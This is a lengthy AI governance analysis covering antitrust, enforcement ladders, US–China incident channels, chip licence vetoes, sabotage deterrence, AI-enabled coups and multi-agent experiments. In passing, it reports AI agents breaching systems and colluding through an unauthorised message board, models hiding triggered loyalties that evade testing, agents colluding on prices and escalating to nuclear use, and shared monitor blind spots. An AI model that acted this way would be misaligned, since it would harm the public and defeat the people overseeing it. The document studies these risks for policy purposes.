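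Developers that appear to coordinate a slowdown risk being sued. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports a lawsuit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow development and so harmed paying subscribers. The lawsuit came within days of their leaders publicly supporting a slower pace. A company's promise to pause if its rivals do could become evidence of an agreement, though publicly supporting the same policy does not prove one.

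Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). A panel of antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. One panellist noted that industries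 have long used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition.

The Justice Department can give guidance in a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters on 8 July 2026 and withdrew a 1987 letter on 5 August, according to *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026). Besides being open to withdrawal, a letter does not stop customers from suing. It is probably enough for joint tests and incident warnings, but companies planning a long slowdown would want something more durable.

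The most secure arrangement would be a law that sets the limit itself. If Congress required every developer to pass certain tests before a larger training run, each could comply without making an agreement with its rivals. Embedded evaluators also raise few antitrust problems, because each company can admit them on its own.

### Whether safety rules protect the largest companies

Ferguson fears that AI companies want rules that keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" and says they should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar worries in Congress. These worries have some economic basis, because fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $5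 million a year, that is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion and half of revenue for one that brings in $10 million.

Thresholds address much of this objection. The laws in California and New York reserve their main duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, for whom the same $5 million is at most 1 per cent of revenue. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a plan for a standards body that would also exempt start-ups and academic systems, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. But because training keeps getting more efficient, regulators would eventually have to extend some duties to smaller developers whose models showed dangerous abilities.

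Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, because they could not meet some proposed duties at all. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that a Democratic congressman plans to push, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, but a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Such a rule could effectively ban the open release of even harmless models, while hardly affecting companies that sell access to closed ones.

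An open release cannot be undone, so it should have to pass a stricter test beforehand. Regulators could judge every developer's model by whether a user could do serious harm with it in the form released. A closed model would be tested with its safeguards on, and an open one with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them. Harmless open models would pass. An open-weight developer might have to hold back its most capable system, which would be a real commercial loss, but the reason would be the system's danger, not the developer's size.

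Who writes the test still matters. Hassabis proposes a board with a majority of independent experts and some seats for open-source representatives. Federal law forbids FINRA rules that burden competition unnecessarily, and the SEC reviews new FINRA rules before they take effect. The same protections would answer much of Gomez's objection, but it would still apply to an authority that three leading developers ran without government oversight, especially if that authority also certified the auditors their competitors depended on.

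### Making market access conditional on safety

Governments can bind foreign developers by controlling access to their markets. Hassabis's plan would begin with voluntary tests up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them to enter the American market. A developer that weakened its procedures after a change of leader would then lose sales as well as some goodwill.

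Other countries could do the same together. In an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU should admit to their markets only developers that accept pre-release tests and independent audits. A company that earned 30 per cent of its revenue in those countries would accept a cost of 2 per cent to keep it. It might not accept that cost for one small country, so the countries would need to set common standards and recognise one another's audits.

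A company can respond by withholding its product. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. People in an excluded country can also download open weights from elsewhere, though businesses there would risk penalties for using them. A ban on sales also gives governments no leverage over a military project that has no customers, or over a developer that keeps its best system for its own use.

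## Responding to violations and to new dangerous projects

Fines and closed markets will not stop every project, so members of a safety agreement would need stronger measures too. They would also need a way to respond to dangerous projects started by outsiders, who never agreed to the rules.

### From a warning to the use of force

Governments and companies could first notify the other parties, then inspect the project, suspend its access to chips, penalise those responsible and, if all that fails, coerce them. Each step does more damage than the one before if the suspicion is wrong, so each should require better evidence. The times below are rough judgements.

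| Step | Who could act | Evidence needed | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | Any developer, monitor or government that sees a warning sign | One credible alarm | Hours to days |
| Inspect | Embedded evaluators, regulators or an agreed international team | An alarm that the project has not explained | Days at a member's site, months elsewhere |
| Suspend compute | Cloud companies, chip suppliers, governments | A second, independent sign, or a refusal to admit inspectors | Minutes for rented chips, much longer for owned ones |
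| Penalise | Regulators and courts; groups of states if the offender is a state | Proof of the breach and of who ordered it | Months to years |
| Coerce | Governments | Strong evidence of grave and imminent danger after other steps have failed | Hours to carry out, weeks or more to decide |

Most first alarms are false, so a notice should carry no penalty. It might be only a request to explain why a site is drawing more power than its declared chips need.

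A member would already have agreed to admit inspectors at short notice, so refusing them would be a breach. Investigating a non-member may mean relying on satellite images, sales records and informers. A state can also disguise diverted chips as ordinary losses (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). If 2 per cent of registered chips normally go missing, a country with 500,000 of them could divert 10,000, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, without attracting much attention. If the normal loss were 0.1 per cent, it could hide only 500.

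Suspension should come before full proof because it is easy to reverse. It can also be quick if the legal powers already exist. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the American rule on renting chips abroad took effect three days after the government announced it. But a project that owns its chips can use them for years after its supplier stops selling to it. Only the local government could then cut off the electricity or seal the building, and that government may be running the project.

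A penalty on a state, like a fine on a company, has to outweigh the expected gain from cheating, but it usually takes much longer to impose. An exile group revealed Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. The United States and China could each veto Council sanctions against themselves, so an agreement that includes both would have to specify its penalties in advance.

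### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, now have at least an outline for the first step. On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a statement in which the Chinese government promises both. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led a first round of talks earlier that month. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel lets each government warn the other, but the announcements gave neither side a right to inspect anything and set no penalties.

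They also left open what would count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects the control of nuclear weapons.

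Triolo adds that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot pass on what it does not know. Those reports could take weeks. After the Hugging Face attack began, OpenAI took nine days to find the probable link to its own agents. If it had then used the full 15 days that California allows for reporting most serious incidents, state officials would have heard 24 days after the attack began. They would still have had to tell the US government before it could tell China's.

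Progress since September has been modest. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

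Bessent later said that the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from a Taiwanese newspaper group, gave the date of the next dialogue as 27 November. No public account of that meeting seems to have appeared by early December.

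Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that present relations allow. Abiri is more ambitious, proposing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If the governments agreed on those steps, each could use the channel to warn the other about a developer that had skipped them, as well as to report accidents.

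### Whether a response arrives in time

Even a well-designed response fails if the project finishes first. To use invented numbers, suppose a company secretly begins a training run of 10^26 FLOP on about 4,200 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. The run will take nine months. If intelligence agencies need four months to notice the site, inspectors need two to confirm what is happening there, and governments need two to agree on what to do, one month remains to stop the run. A further delay of more than a month at any stage would let it finish.

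If algorithms become three times as efficient, the same chips finish the run in three months and the response comes five months late. Even a 12.5 per cent gain shortens the run to eight months and uses up the whole margin. If efficiency triples every year, the pace assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, a gain of that size takes about 39 days.

| Case | Detect | Confirm | Decide | Run takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
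| Original | 4 months | 2 months | 2 months | 9 months | 1 month to spare |
| Algorithms three times more efficient | 4 months | 2 months | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months late |
| The same, with instant detection | 0 | 2 months | 2 months | 3 months | 1 month late |
| The same, with every step faster | 1 month | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 months | 1 month to spare |

Governments that take four months to confirm a violation and decide on a response would be late even if they detected the run on its first day, so better sensors would not be enough. They could save time by suspending a project's use of its chips as soon as a second test supports the first alarm, and arguing about penalties afterwards. Karnofsky suggests that Congress could authorise the president in advance to act on a formal recommendation from an international AI agency. That might cut the decision time from months to days, though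 it would also give a mistaken recommendation more force.

Investigators can also gain time by looking for a project before it starts computing. If the company needs four months to buy and install its chips, and a registry lets agencies start looking when the company places its first order, they have thirteen months in the original case instead of nine. After the threefold gain in efficiency, they have seven months, one too few for an eight-month response. The early start would be just enough if the decision also took two weeks instead of two months.

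The deadline can be even shorter for abilities that spread through published models. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a closed model could help a novice attack a water system in January, an open one might be able to do so by May, halfway through an eight-month response. By then the open model's training run would be over, so it would be too late to stop it, even if nobody had hidden anything.

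The four-month lag is an average for general ability, so a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or more slowly. A developer that tests a model internally for several months before release also sees the danger earlier than a comparison of released models suggests. If open developers progress partly by training on closed models' answers, stricter checks on bulk use of those models might lengthen the lag. Even so, a group of careful developers that plans to stay a year ahead of everyone else would need a lead about three times as long as the present one.

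### Licences that a rival can withhold

Rivals could respond much faster if they could stop one another's computing directly. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto, under which every powerful chip needs an operating licence that expires unless each group of participating states renews it. The chip would check the licence with a built-in mechanism like FlexHEG's guarantee processor, so the chip's owner could not simply ignore the expiry date.

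If licences lasted 30 days and expired on staggered dates, China could shut down a third of American chips within ten days, and all of them within 30, by refusing to renew their licences. The United States could do the same to Chinese chips. Neither would have to prove a breach or persuade a court, and both could restore the licences once they settled the dispute. Shorter licences would let the veto take effect faster, but a lost connection or a bureaucratic mistake could then shut down an economy's AI within days.

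Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto regularly. It would mainly affect bargaining, because a state that had fallen behind could credibly ask the leader to slow down or share its technology. They also consider a narrower veto, limited to training runs that push the frontier and large new deployments of existing models. Using this version would do less damage to hospitals and banks, but it is harder to build because the chip would have to detect what it was computing.

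The arrangement depends on conditions that would be hard to meet. Nearly all powerful chips would need the mechanism, all sides would have to trust it, and the leading state would have to accept it. If the leader has 80 per cent of the chips and its rival has 20 per cent, the leader would lose four times as much computing power in a mutual shutdown, so the rival would favour the arrangement and the leader would refuse it. A leader might still agree if it feared sabotage more than that loss, or if its lead was shrinking anyway.

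States might also use the veto to win disputes unrelated to safety. The United States already withholds chips from China partly to stay ahead, and Beijing threatened countermeasures in November, so each would expect the other to use licences in the same way. The ability to retaliate would discourage this somewhat. Whoever designs the licensing mechanism could also hide in it a way to disable other countries' chips in breach of the rules. Aarne and Petrie, discussing security processors in general, suggest fitting two, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. In their example, this raises the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost, which seems small for a system on which whole economies would depend.

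### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals can already stop one another's projects more crudely, by sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because it expects the other to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive attempt to dominate through AI should expect rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds, which gives the state less reason to try. Rivals might begin by secretly corrupting a training run and, if necessary, go on to attack data centres or their power supply.

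MAIM has four main premises. Rivals must regard another state's superintelligence as a threat serious enough to justify an attack. They must be able to detect it before it is built, and to do damage that takes a long time to repair. The target must believe all this and still prefer holding back to fighting. Hendrycks and his co-authors think large projects are visible and vulnerable enough that the major powers already deter each other in this way. Aarne and Petrie call the mutual veto a less explosive variant of the same idea.

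| | Mutual veto | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| How a rival stops a project | It lets the licences expire | It damages software, power supply or buildings |
| Consent of the target | Needed in advance | Not needed |
| Cost of a mistake | Lost computing time | Lost facilities, possibly a war |
| Secret projects | Stops only chips that have the mechanism | Reaches any project that spies can find |
| Availability | No suitable chip is on sale | Available now |

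Critics doubt that anyone could say when an attack would be justified. AI improves in small steps, and no single model marks the start of an attempt to dominate the world. A rival that waits for certainty may act too late, but acting earlier risks wrecking a harmless project. Defenders of MAIM reply that nuclear deterrence has survived decades of vague red lines, and that governments could announce clearer ones, such as handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. But a data centre can switch from serving customers to automating research within a day, so rivals would struggle to see when someone had crossed that line. A misjudgement does much less harm under the veto, though the line is no clearer.

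Sabotage could also lead to war, because a government whose power plants are failing may not know whether the attack is a limited strike on AI or the start of an invasion. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states tell each other in advance which responses they would use, and that they build data centres away from cities. Both measures would help, but they depend on each side correctly interpreting the other's restraint during a crisis, and the current US–China channel has no published procedure for that. Aligned AI could make the problem worse. If it finds and repairs software flaws faster than spies can exploit them, covert cyber sabotage will stop working, and a rival that still feels threatened will have only bombing as an option.

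Hidden projects are a problem for both schemes. The threat of attack encourages states to hide their work. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq replaced its open nuclear programme with a larger, secret one. Defenders of MAIM can answer that frontier AI needs so much power and so many chips and staff that secrets leak, but this answer is stronger for the largest training runs than for a project that needs a few thousand chips. A secret data centre would also escape the veto if it used old or unlicensed chips. Smuggled licensed chips would stop working when their licences ran out, however well hidden they were, so over time the veto would shrink the stock available for secret work. A sensible agreement would use vetoes for the chips they can control and keep the threat of coercion for the rest.

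### Drastic measures and who should judge them

Karnofsky reserves force for cases where dangerous AI deployment has to stop worldwide and milder measures can't stop it. His imagined agency, IAIA, might then recommend that governments suppress AI projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military intervention. He mentions earlier efforts to suppress dangerous technologies such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The argument is that if an unsafe system could kill a large part of humanity, even a serious international crisis may be the smaller harm.

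Karnofsky thinks such an appeal is more likely to succeed if it comes from people governments already know and trust. An official who hears for the first time that a rival is months from a decisive technology may conclude that their own country should deploy it first. A company could also call for force, but Karnofsky expects it to have less influence than a respected agency, and it would have an obvious interest in shutting down competitors.

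Karnofsky also considers an option riskier than force, which is to use an AI that could itself turn out to be catastrophically misaligned. Magma and IAIA might favour this because standing by while others deploy their own AIs seems even more dangerous. He calls it a true last resort and warns that whoever makes the decision will probably be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first. Developers with aligned AI should not need to take that risk with their current systems, although they might face it again with the next generation. The same bias affects decisions about force, because a government that stands to gain from destroying a rival's data centre will find the evidence against the rival more convincing than a neutral party would.

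Letting each government decide alone whether to attack a project raises the risk of a mistaken attack. Suppose five governments each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to attack a harmless project. The chance that at least one attacks is about 41 per cent. If three of the five had to agree, the chance would fall below 1 per cent. They would also be very unlikely to miss a real danger if each had a 90 per cent chance of recognising it. Allies that rely on the same intelligence would share some mistakes, so the rule should require at least one vote from a government with no stake in the rivalry.

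### Giving outsiders less reason to build

Threats work better when the other side also has a good alternative. Suppose a country could build its own advanced AI for $40 billion and expects $100 billion in benefits. If it already gets $80 billion in benefits from access to somebody else's safe system, building its own would add only $20 billion, which is less than the cost. In this example, sharing access removes the economic reason for the project even without a threat.

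The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined the two approaches. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, and a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Every UN country eventually joined. But the substitutes were less strategically valuable than advanced AI, and no country expected to gain power over its neighbours by keeping the old chemicals.

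A country that relies on another's AI also has to worry that the provider will read its questions or cut it off. Aarne and Petrie propose putting a copy of the model on secure chips in the recipient's own country. The recipient could use the model privately but could not copy its weights or remove its safeguards, and the provider could not revoke it. They think a provider could charge a reasonable market price. Like the veto, this needs hardware that does not yet exist, so for now access over the internet is most of what developers can offer.

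Permanent access to shared models reassures members, but it means they can't be punished by losing that access. In the pact that Stafford and Trager modelled, the laggard complies because it would otherwise lose what the leader shares. Developers could get some of the reassurance and some of the deterrence by making access to existing models permanent and access to each new model conditional on compliance. A member that cheated would keep the models it had but fall further behind with each new generation.

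The offer also competes with open-source models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. If such models are about four months behind the best, a country that refuses all conditions loses little by using them. An agreement would have to offer more than a slightly newer model. It could add computing power, help in using AI for medicine, or a vote on the rules. Even these would not satisfy a government that wants AI for a purpose the members would forbid, or that refuses to depend on foreigners for its defence.

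### Hardening society against what gets through

Some dangerous systems will get past every earlier step, so governments should also make attacks less effective. Stronger defences limit the harm done when a response comes late, and they work even against attackers nobody has identified. They also reduce what attackers can expect to gain, which may deter some projects.

Software is the most obvious place to start. A developer whose aligned system can find security flaws could share them privately with the companies that make the software before open models can find the same flaws. By Epoch's estimate, the companies would have about four months to repair them. If they repair 90 per cent of the flaws in that time and 80 per cent of users install each repair, 28 per cent of the openings for attack would remain. Persuading half of the remaining users to install the repairs would cut that to 19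 per cent, while repairing every flaw would cut it only to 20 per cent. Money for hospitals and water companies to update old computers may therefore do about as much good as a more capable AI.

Biological attacks call for physical defences, because a plan is harmless until somebody makes the pathogen. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders against known dangerous sequences, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that guarantee processors inside synthesis machines could block those sequences. A new pathogen might not match any list, but better ventilation, stocks of protective masks and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine would still help, and they would also help in natural epidemics.

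These defences take years to build, whereas a dangerous ability may become public within months, so governments cannot wait for the ability to appear before starting. Protection is also uneven, because a bank can afford constant protection but a small town's water company probably cannot, and an attacker needs only one weak target. If a hostile state used an aligned system with all its resources, ordinary patches and masks would probably only limit the damage.

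## Preventing power grabs and conflict between aligned systems

Inspections, chip limits and fines work mainly against careless developers and outsiders. A developer could follow every safety rule and still use its aligned AI to take over its own country. Two governments could go to war through AI systems that follow their orders exactly. Even without a coup or a war, people could gradually lose influence because companies and governments no longer need their work.

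### When the developer is the danger

An AI system's principal is the person or organisation it works for. If the principal wants to misuse the system, better alignment makes the harm worse, because it makes the system more helpful to the principal and less risky to use, since accidents are less likely. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the bad principal problem. One of their examples is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. The problem does not arise when a customer asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. The chatbot's principal is its developer, who wants it to refuse, so better alignment reduces that kind of misuse.

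Guest and colleagues propose licensing developers, controlling access to large clusters of chips, and protecting model weights from theft. They consider the weights especially important, citing a 2023 finding that anyone who has them can largely remove a language model's safeguards for hundreds of dollars. These measures are suited to stopping a criminal group or a hostile company, but they do little to prevent misuse by the leaders of a licensed developer or by the government that issues the licences. Guest and colleagues also note that restricting large clusters might concentrate power, so keeping AI from one group that would misuse it could strengthen another.

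They also describe a dangerous valley, in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but still too risky for society. Suppose a developer would gain 10 from releasing a system and lose 50 in a catastrophe, while society would gain 20 and lose 1,000. The developer will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 20 per cent, but society benefits only if it is below 2 per cent. At 30 per cent, the developer does not release it. If alignment work lowers the chance to 10 per cent, the developer releases it, and society can expect to lose 80. At 1 per cent, society can expect to gain 10.

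This resembles the risk compensation in the race models, but it can happen even when a developer has no rival. A regulator that licensed each release could apply the 2 per cent limit. Guest and colleagues also mention a Windfall Clause, under which developers would redistribute profits above a very high level. If the developer in the example had to give away half its gain, it would release the system only at a risk below 10 per cent, which would narrow the valley but not close it.

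### How a few people could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Until now, a coup has needed many helpers, and any of them could refuse or expose it. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If each helper had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing a plot, a plot with 1,000 helpers would stay secret about once in 23,000 attempts, and one with ten helpers about nine times in ten. These figures exaggerate the difference, because real helpers influence one another and armies have often obeyed.

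The argument then requires AI that can replace the helpers. Planning, surveillance and hacking need only software, but holding a city still takes physical force. This premise depends on how far armies and police forces automate, and they now rely mostly on people.

Replacing people with AI would matter less if the AI were loyal to the law or to an institution. But a head of government could openly order that military AI obey nobody else. The leaders of an AI company could also sell the army a system with a hidden loyalty to themselves, which would pass the army's tests and later act on the leaders' behalf. Testers would struggle to find such a loyalty if only a secret phrase activated it, because they would have no reason to try that phrase. A system with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to a successor that it helped to train.

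Finally, a few insiders may control abilities that nobody else has. A developer's newest model could do the work of thousands of expert hackers, weapons designers and strategists for months before outsiders could use anything similar. This part of the argument is weaker when several developers have similarly capable models. Hidden loyalties are a more serious concern in a multipolar world, because plotters with a contract to supply the army could exploit them without a lead over their rivals.

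Unreliable AI gives coup plotters a reason to be cautious. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could easily take power for itself. Aligned AI would remove this deterrent.

Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards, but each has a weakness.

| Route to power | Safeguard | Main weakness |
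|---|---|---|
| Official AI obeys one leader | AI that refuses to help with a coup; rules for government use | The leader may control whoever writes the rules |
| A developer hides a loyalty in its AI | Outside audits; security against tampering by insiders | Tests can miss a rare trigger |
| A few insiders have the strongest AI | Access for several independent bodies | Wider access makes theft easier |
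| One supplier equips the whole government | Several independent suppliers | More suppliers make it likelier that one is disloyal |

A model's refusals work only if nobody can use a version without them. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders in AI and named them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, but developers also remove refusals on purpose to test dangerous abilities, so an executive may have access to a model that will help with anything.

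Using three suppliers is safer than using one only if two loyal systems can contain a disloyal one. If each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of hiding a loyalty in its systems, there is only a one in 8,000 chance that all three do, but a 14 per cent chance that at least one does. A government that gave one supplier its weapons and another its communications would not get this protection.

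### Whether rivals would expose a plot or join it

Rival developers have the skill to recognise a plot and usually a motive to expose it, but they could also join. A small group of developers can collude more easily than a large one because each member gets a larger share of the gains. Suppose each developer's present position is worth 10 to it, control of the country would be worth 90 in total to the plotters, and a failed plot would leave them with nothing. Three plotters would get 30 each, so joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in three. Two plotters would get 45 each and need only a chance above 22 per cent. Nine plotters would get 10 each, so they would gain nothing even if success were certain.

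Plotters must also trust each other not to take everything afterwards, and distrust of this kind has undone many alliances. AI that could prove it would keep a bargain would help plotters as much as honest governments. Developers in the same country are also a weaker check than they appear, because one government can give orders to them all. Foreign rivals are less likely to join a plot, but they may learn of it too late or be unable to stop it without force.

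Inspectors need checking too, since an inspection body with continuing access to every developer could start a plot or help hide one. If it used the same AI model for all its monitoring, anyone who secretly controlled that model could disable every check at once. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when AI agents share a weakness, their joint failure can look like agreement, so a unanimous report that nothing is wrong is weak evidence. The people who plant violations to test the monitoring should work for a different organisation from those who run it.

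### Why loyal systems can still fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that could foresee its result would usually do better to settle without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they sometimes fail to. Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can expect 50 from war and B 30, so both would prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 and B the rest.

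A deal can fail because one side has private information. If a secret cyberweapon raises A's chance of winning to 85 per cent, A can expect 75 from war and will refuse anything less. B still believes the chance is 60 per cent and will concede at most 70. A could announce the weapon, but B would suspect a bluff, and proving it exists might show B how to defend itself.

A deal can also fail because promises are not credible. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 60 per cent today, but its AI will raise that chance to 90 per cent next year. B could then expect nothing from a war, so A could demand everything. A may sincerely promise not to, but B cannot hold A to the promise and can still expect 30 by attacking now.

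An advantage in striking first can make a deal impossible. Suppose two sides are fighting over something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and whoever attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each side can then expect 60 from attacking first, and no division of 100 gives both of them 60. With these losses, both sides can prefer a deal to attacking only if the first attacker's chance of winning is below 60 per cent.

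In each case, a faithful AI system would keep its government's secrets and carry out the government's attack. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes another danger, a "flash war". Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and set it to retaliate with full force against any attack. One system malfunctions, reports an attack and starts a war that kills everyone. In another version, the warnings go to people who have public orders to retaliate, and the result is the same.

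Even a perfectly reliable system could receive false data from a broken or hacked sensor. If each of two countries had a one in 1,000 chance a year of a false alarm that started a war, the chance of war over 20 years would be about 4 per cent. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described an agreement on human control of military decisions. That agreement would do little to reduce this risk if the people involved had only minutes to decide and saw only the system's output.

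### How AI could prevent or provoke a war

AI could reduce the problem of private information by checking claims without revealing secrets. An AI inspector that both sides trust could confirm to B that A's cyberweapon works without revealing how. B would then see that A's chance of winning was 85 per cent, and both would prefer any deal that gave A between 75 and 95 to fighting. But AI may also create more secrets to check. A government can count missiles from a satellite, whereas a decisive hacking ability might fit on a few drives. Advanced AI could also fabricate convincing evidence of weapons that don't exist.

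Aligned AI could also make promises more credible. In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Maas and Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that refuse orders that would break a treaty. Two governments that agreed not to attack each other's power grids could train such a model together, and use fingerprints of its weights to check that their military data centres were running it. Either government could still retrain or replace the model, but the other would notice the changed fingerprint. If building and testing a replacement took three months, the other government would have up to that long to respond.

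Such a system could work even if it were breakable, provided that the other side could respond before a replacement was ready. A government could get around it with a hidden second system that lacked the rule, so the governments would still have to search for undeclared data centres. They would also need to agree on who interprets the treaty. Each side's AI could refer unclear orders to a joint panel, though a government under attack might not wait for an answer. Rapid progress in AI also makes promises harder to trust, because a country slightly ahead today may be far ahead next year.

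AI could reduce the danger of a first strike by speeding up negotiation and repairing weaknesses that would otherwise tempt an attacker. AI negotiators could work without breaks and compare thousands of possible deals in an hour. But AI would also speed up attacks, and a government that expected to lose its defences within minutes might let a machine decide whether to retaliate. The two sides could agree to build a delay of, say, 24 hours into their offensive systems. That would help only if each could verify the other's delay, which is harder than counting chips.

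### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have tested whether AI agents cooperate, though much of the detailed work used models that are now well out of date. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues put five agents in charge of a simulated lake containing 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch doubled, up to 100 tons, so the agents could take ten tons each every month without exhausting the lake. Over a year each would get 120 tons, compared with 20 if they emptied it at once. The agents could discuss their plans, but even with the best model, the shared resource survived in fewer than 54 per cent of runs across this and two similar settings. Agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

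Cooperation between agents is less desirable when it harms outsiders. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices but could not talk, and nobody had told them to collude. They still charged more than they would have under ordinary competition, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated far more openly, through a message board they were not supposed to have.

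In another 2024 experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had eight agents play rival countries for 14 simulated days. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases agents used nuclear weapons.

These experiments show that cooperation and collusion can depend on wording, and that agents can coordinate without being told to. They are weak evidence about advanced aligned systems, because the agents were not carrying out the considered wishes of real governments. The agents also could not inspect each other's weights or bind themselves to an agreement, so the proposed methods for making promises credible remain untested.

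### Losing influence without a villain

Critch also describes a slower failure he calls the Production Web. Software learns to manage companies more profitably than people can, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and manufacturing start trading mainly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. Goods become so cheap that courts can find no harm to consumers. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but by then people depend on them too heavily to stop them.

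Critch varies the details. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same because competition pushes every company in the same direction. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends to continue no matter which company or AI carries out each step. Stopping one company's AI would not be enough, because a competitor would take that company's place.

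Critch's story only partly fits a world of aligned AI, because its companies run on systems whose goals their boards don't understand. If the systems did what the boards intended, the boards could order them to protect the water supply. The boards might still hesitate to do so before their competitors did, but regulation can solve that problem more easily than it can solve the problem of hidden goals.

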